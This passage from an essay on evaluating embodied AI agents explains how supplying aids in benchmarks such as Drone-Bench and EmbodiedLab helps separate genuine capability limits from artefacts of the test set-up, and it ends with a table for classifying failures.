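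Wang and colleagues had other AI models write the stage labels from videos and logs, and these labels are weak evidence of causes. The models listed perception as a cause in only 4% of Standard failures, yet giving GPT-6 Astra the exact state of every object raised its success rate by 17 percentage points. Some of that gain might come from easier planning, but the labels very likely miss many perception errors, because a wrong estimate of an object's state often looks the same as a wrong movement. The labels are useful for choosing which interventions to try, but interventions such as supplying the exact object states are better evidence of the cause.

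### One weak stage can stop the whole task

A robot can do well at most stages of a task and still fail to complete it. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, a test in which AI models write software for a drone to find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs divided the job into five sub-tasks: building a map from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, detecting the person, and keeping them in view.

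To set a baseline, people at Andon Labs worked with coding agents to write an algorithm for each sub-task. They then combined the algorithms and completed the whole job on a real drone, which proves that the parts are enough when they all work. A model passes a sub-task if it does at least as well as the algorithm for it. The baseline shows what one capable team achieved with current tools, not the best possible result or what people could do without AI. A model's software may still be useful if it falls short of this baseline.

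The best of the 15 models tested, Claude Fable 5, reached the baseline on four of the five sub-tasks in at least one of ten simulated runs. Its average run reached the baseline on three. Across the models, the best runs were about six months ahead of the average ones. Some gap is inevitable, because a model with a 10% chance of reaching the baseline in a single run has a 65% chance of reaching it at least once in ten.

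Map-building was the exception, scoring only about 47% of the baseline. On the real drone, Fable 5 detected and followed the person better than the baseline algorithms did, but it couldn't fly from room to room. Errors in its map carried over into locating the drone and planning its path, and it steered at a wall that it mistook for a doorway. An average over the five sub-tasks would look good and hide this failure. The whole job fails if any stage fails, so even if each of five stages worked 90% of the time and failed independently, the job would succeed only 59% of the time.

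Anthropic expects the whole job to come suddenly within reach once models can build the map. This is plausible, but the other sub-task scores come from simulation, so a good map might reveal further problems on the real drone. A team could check by replacing the model's map with the baseline's and leaving the rest of the software unchanged. If the drone still failed, the team could replace the next stage as well, and continue until it worked. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tests an agent's memory in a similar way, step by step. It first gives the agent perfect retrieval from its own notes, then skips the notes and gives it the original passages that contain the answer. A jump in the score at one step suggests that the part replaced there was causing failures.

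Drone-Bench tested a slow-moving drone in one office with few people, and stronger models have come out since. Its design is still a good way to avoid assuming that a system works because several of its components do.

### Poor manipulation or poor experimental method?

A robot in a laboratory can fail because it knocks over the apparatus or because it takes too few readings. Gao and colleagues separated these causes in *EmbodiedLab*, their set of simulated science experiments, by taking over more and more of the physical work.

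Under native control, the agent sees camera images and moves the arm by setting joint positions and opening or closing the gripper. The next level adds exact depth measurements and software that plans a path around obstacles. A further level adds ready-made skills, such as grasping, placing and pressing, which the researchers extracted from successful runs by the strongest agents. They gave these skills only to the four weaker agents.

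Depth and path planning raised success on the 30 measurement tasks by 0 to 10 points. Six of the seven agents improved and none got worse, so the aids probably help a little. The gain may be small because neither aid handles contact, when parts slip from the gripper or tip over.

The ready-made skills had a larger effect, adding 10 to 27 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 13% to 40%. But even with these skills, the four weaker agents gathered enough readings in only 40% to 77% of their runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 90% without them. The weaker agents may also plan experiments poorly, or the skills may not have been good enough, since they always keep the robot's hand pointing down, which won't suit every object.

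A cleaner comparison used five of the tasks, one each from mechanics, electricity, optics, thermal physics and chemistry. In one condition, the agents received a handout with the method and formulas but still had to operate the apparatus. In another, software carried out any physically possible operation they asked for, such as moving a part or pressing a button, but the agents still had to decide what to do and read the instruments through the cameras. A further condition combined the two aids.

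| What the agent received | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native control | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| The method | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Every operation executed | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| The method and every operation executed | 80% | 70% | 40% |

The handout alone made no difference, but this doesn't show that the agents already knew the method, because an agent that can't place a weight on a spring balance can't benefit from good instructions for using one. When software handled the apparatus (third row), the agents mostly succeeded without the handout. So in these five tasks they could work out a good enough method, and the main obstacle was operating the apparatus.

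Calculation wasn't the problem either. When Gao and colleagues gave the agents correct instrument readings as text on 27 tasks, the agents computed the right answer 96% to 100% of the time.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues suggest that agents with the handout followed its steps without adapting to what was happening. In one case, an agent did read a pointer before the tray had stopped moving. But judging by the scores, each agent had only two runs per task, or ten in each condition. Together, the three agents succeeded five fewer times in 30 runs with the handout than in 30 without it, which could easily be chance. The gains of 70 to 80 points from having every operation executed are much too large to be chance.

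Executing the operations for the agents also made the work much shorter. In this condition, agents averaged 56 operations and 30 observations per run, while GPT-6 Astra under native control averaged 977 tool calls across the whole benchmark. Some of the gain may therefore come from having fewer chances to lose track of the experiment. The 90% measures whether GPT-6 Astra can run an experiment when something else carries out the operations, not how often it could do these experiments with a robot.

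Poor method does seem to cause failures elsewhere in the benchmark. Between 49% and 56% of the three strongest agents' failed runs ended after the agent had gathered enough readings. In some of these runs the agent then submitted a wrong result, sometimes because it misread a single digit, and in others it didn't return the apparatus to its original state. Failures to restore the apparatus are still partly failures of manipulation, since the agent had often put a part back in the wrong place or knocked it over.

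Experimental method matters more in the five optimization tasks, such as building the strongest possible bridge from limited materials, because the agent has to compare designs. In 80% of runs, agents measured at most one design. Of the failed runs that agents ended themselves, about half ended with more than a third of the time budget unused. But in 66% of all runs the agent never measured a design of its own, often because it couldn't assemble one, so these results don't necessarily show poor experimental method. To find out how well the agents would compare designs, someone would have to carry out the operations for them on these tasks too.

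### Interpreting an aid that helps

When an aid improves the score, the problem it addresses was limiting performance in that set-up. For example, the compass in Berman and colleagues' navigation tests showed that orientation was a problem for those models with those cameras. A robot with a wider view might not need the compass, and a different model might fail at something else before orientation became a problem.

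The size of the improvement from each kind of perfect feedback doesn't rank a model's abilities from weakest to strongest. *SCOPER* (2026) gave embodied agents one kind of perfect feedback at a time. Telling them the true state of every visible object raised success by 2.1 to 3.6 points, and telling them whether their last action had worked raised it by 6.8 to 12.4. These results don't show that the agents see well and check their work badly, because the two kinds of feedback contain different amounts of information, and knowing whether an action worked is more directly useful for deciding what to do next. *SCOPER* concludes only that it is worth building explicit checks into these agents.

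A team that thinks it has found a cause should also check whether the failure returns in new situations where that cause is present. *ProbeAgent* (2026) does this for computer tasks. If an agent calculates a result but doesn't deliver the required file, the method creates other tasks with the same requirement but different content, such as a database task and a spreadsheet task. A robotics team that suspects reflections could try a glass door, a mirror and a polished cabinet. If the robot has trouble only with the original door, reflections in general are probably not the cause.

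### Interpreting an aid that doesn't help

An aid can fail to raise the score for at least three reasons: the model didn't need it, the model didn't use it properly, or a second bottleneck hid its effect. You can often tell from the logs whether the model used the aid. In the *Embodied First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra requested the exact state of objects, so ignoring the information doesn't fully explain its poor results at stages that required precision. A second bottleneck is harder to detect, because the model can use the aid correctly and still fail later for another reason.

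Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, gives an example from an investment program that contains no language model. One part of the program estimates the state of the market, and another uses the estimate to generate scenarios. The original estimates were poor, but replacing them with the true state produced no detectable improvement because the scenario generator discarded most of the information. Even with the true state as input, it reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between good markets and crises. Bypassing the generator did improve the results. Alzahrani therefore records the first replacement as "unresolved" and doesn't take it as proof that the estimates were good enough.

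A team can look for hidden bottlenecks by testing two aids separately and together, as Wang and colleagues did with state and resets. With only a few dozen trials, supplying every plausible aid at once is often a better start. If the robot still always fails, testing each aid alone is unlikely to find the cause. If it succeeds, the team can remove the aids one at a time and see when the failures return. Even then, a small experiment can find only large bottlenecks.

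### Deciding what the failures mean

A team can use the table below to classify a failure as a capability limit, an artefact or undecided. A failure is a capability limit if it persists when the task is solvable and the model has adequate information and controls and a fair number of attempts. It is an artefact if the test setting causes it, not a lack of the ability being tested. If the evidence doesn't show which, the failure is undecided.

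| Result | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has completed the task through the model's interface | Undecided | Find a reference solution or redesign the task |
| A plain rerun passes about as many of the failures as the aid does | Undecided | Run more trials or try a stronger aid |
| Fixing something unrelated to the ability, such as a harness that ends the session early, removes the failures | Artefact | Keep the fix and repeat the test |
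| An aid doesn't help, and the logs show that the model didn't use it | Undecided | Explain the aid better and try again |
| An aid doesn't help, and the model used it but failed at a later stage | Undecided | Supply help with both stages |
| A fair aid removes some failures but not others | Artefact for those it removes, undecided for the rest | Keep the aid and investigate what remains |
| The failures stop only when an aid performs the ability under test, although a reference solution manages without it | Capability limit, if serious changes to the prompt, tools, reasoning and practice haven't helped | Report the scores with and without the aid |
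| The failures persist with every fair aid, separately and together, although a reference solution succeeds | Capability limit, under the same condition | Name the model, the harness and the effort allowed |

By these rules, Gemini's failures after Antigravity ended the session are artefacts if the claim is about robot control. The cause of GPT-6 Astra's lower score in Claude Code is undecided, because the adapter could be responsible. The results on the five *EmbodiedLab* tasks should also be treated as undecided until someone has tried higher reasoning effort and some practice with the arm, because GPT-6 Astra ran at medium effort and each run allowed only one submission. Still, these results come close to showing a capability limit in manipulation, since a reference solution completes the tasks through the public interface and the agents mostly succeed once software does the handling.
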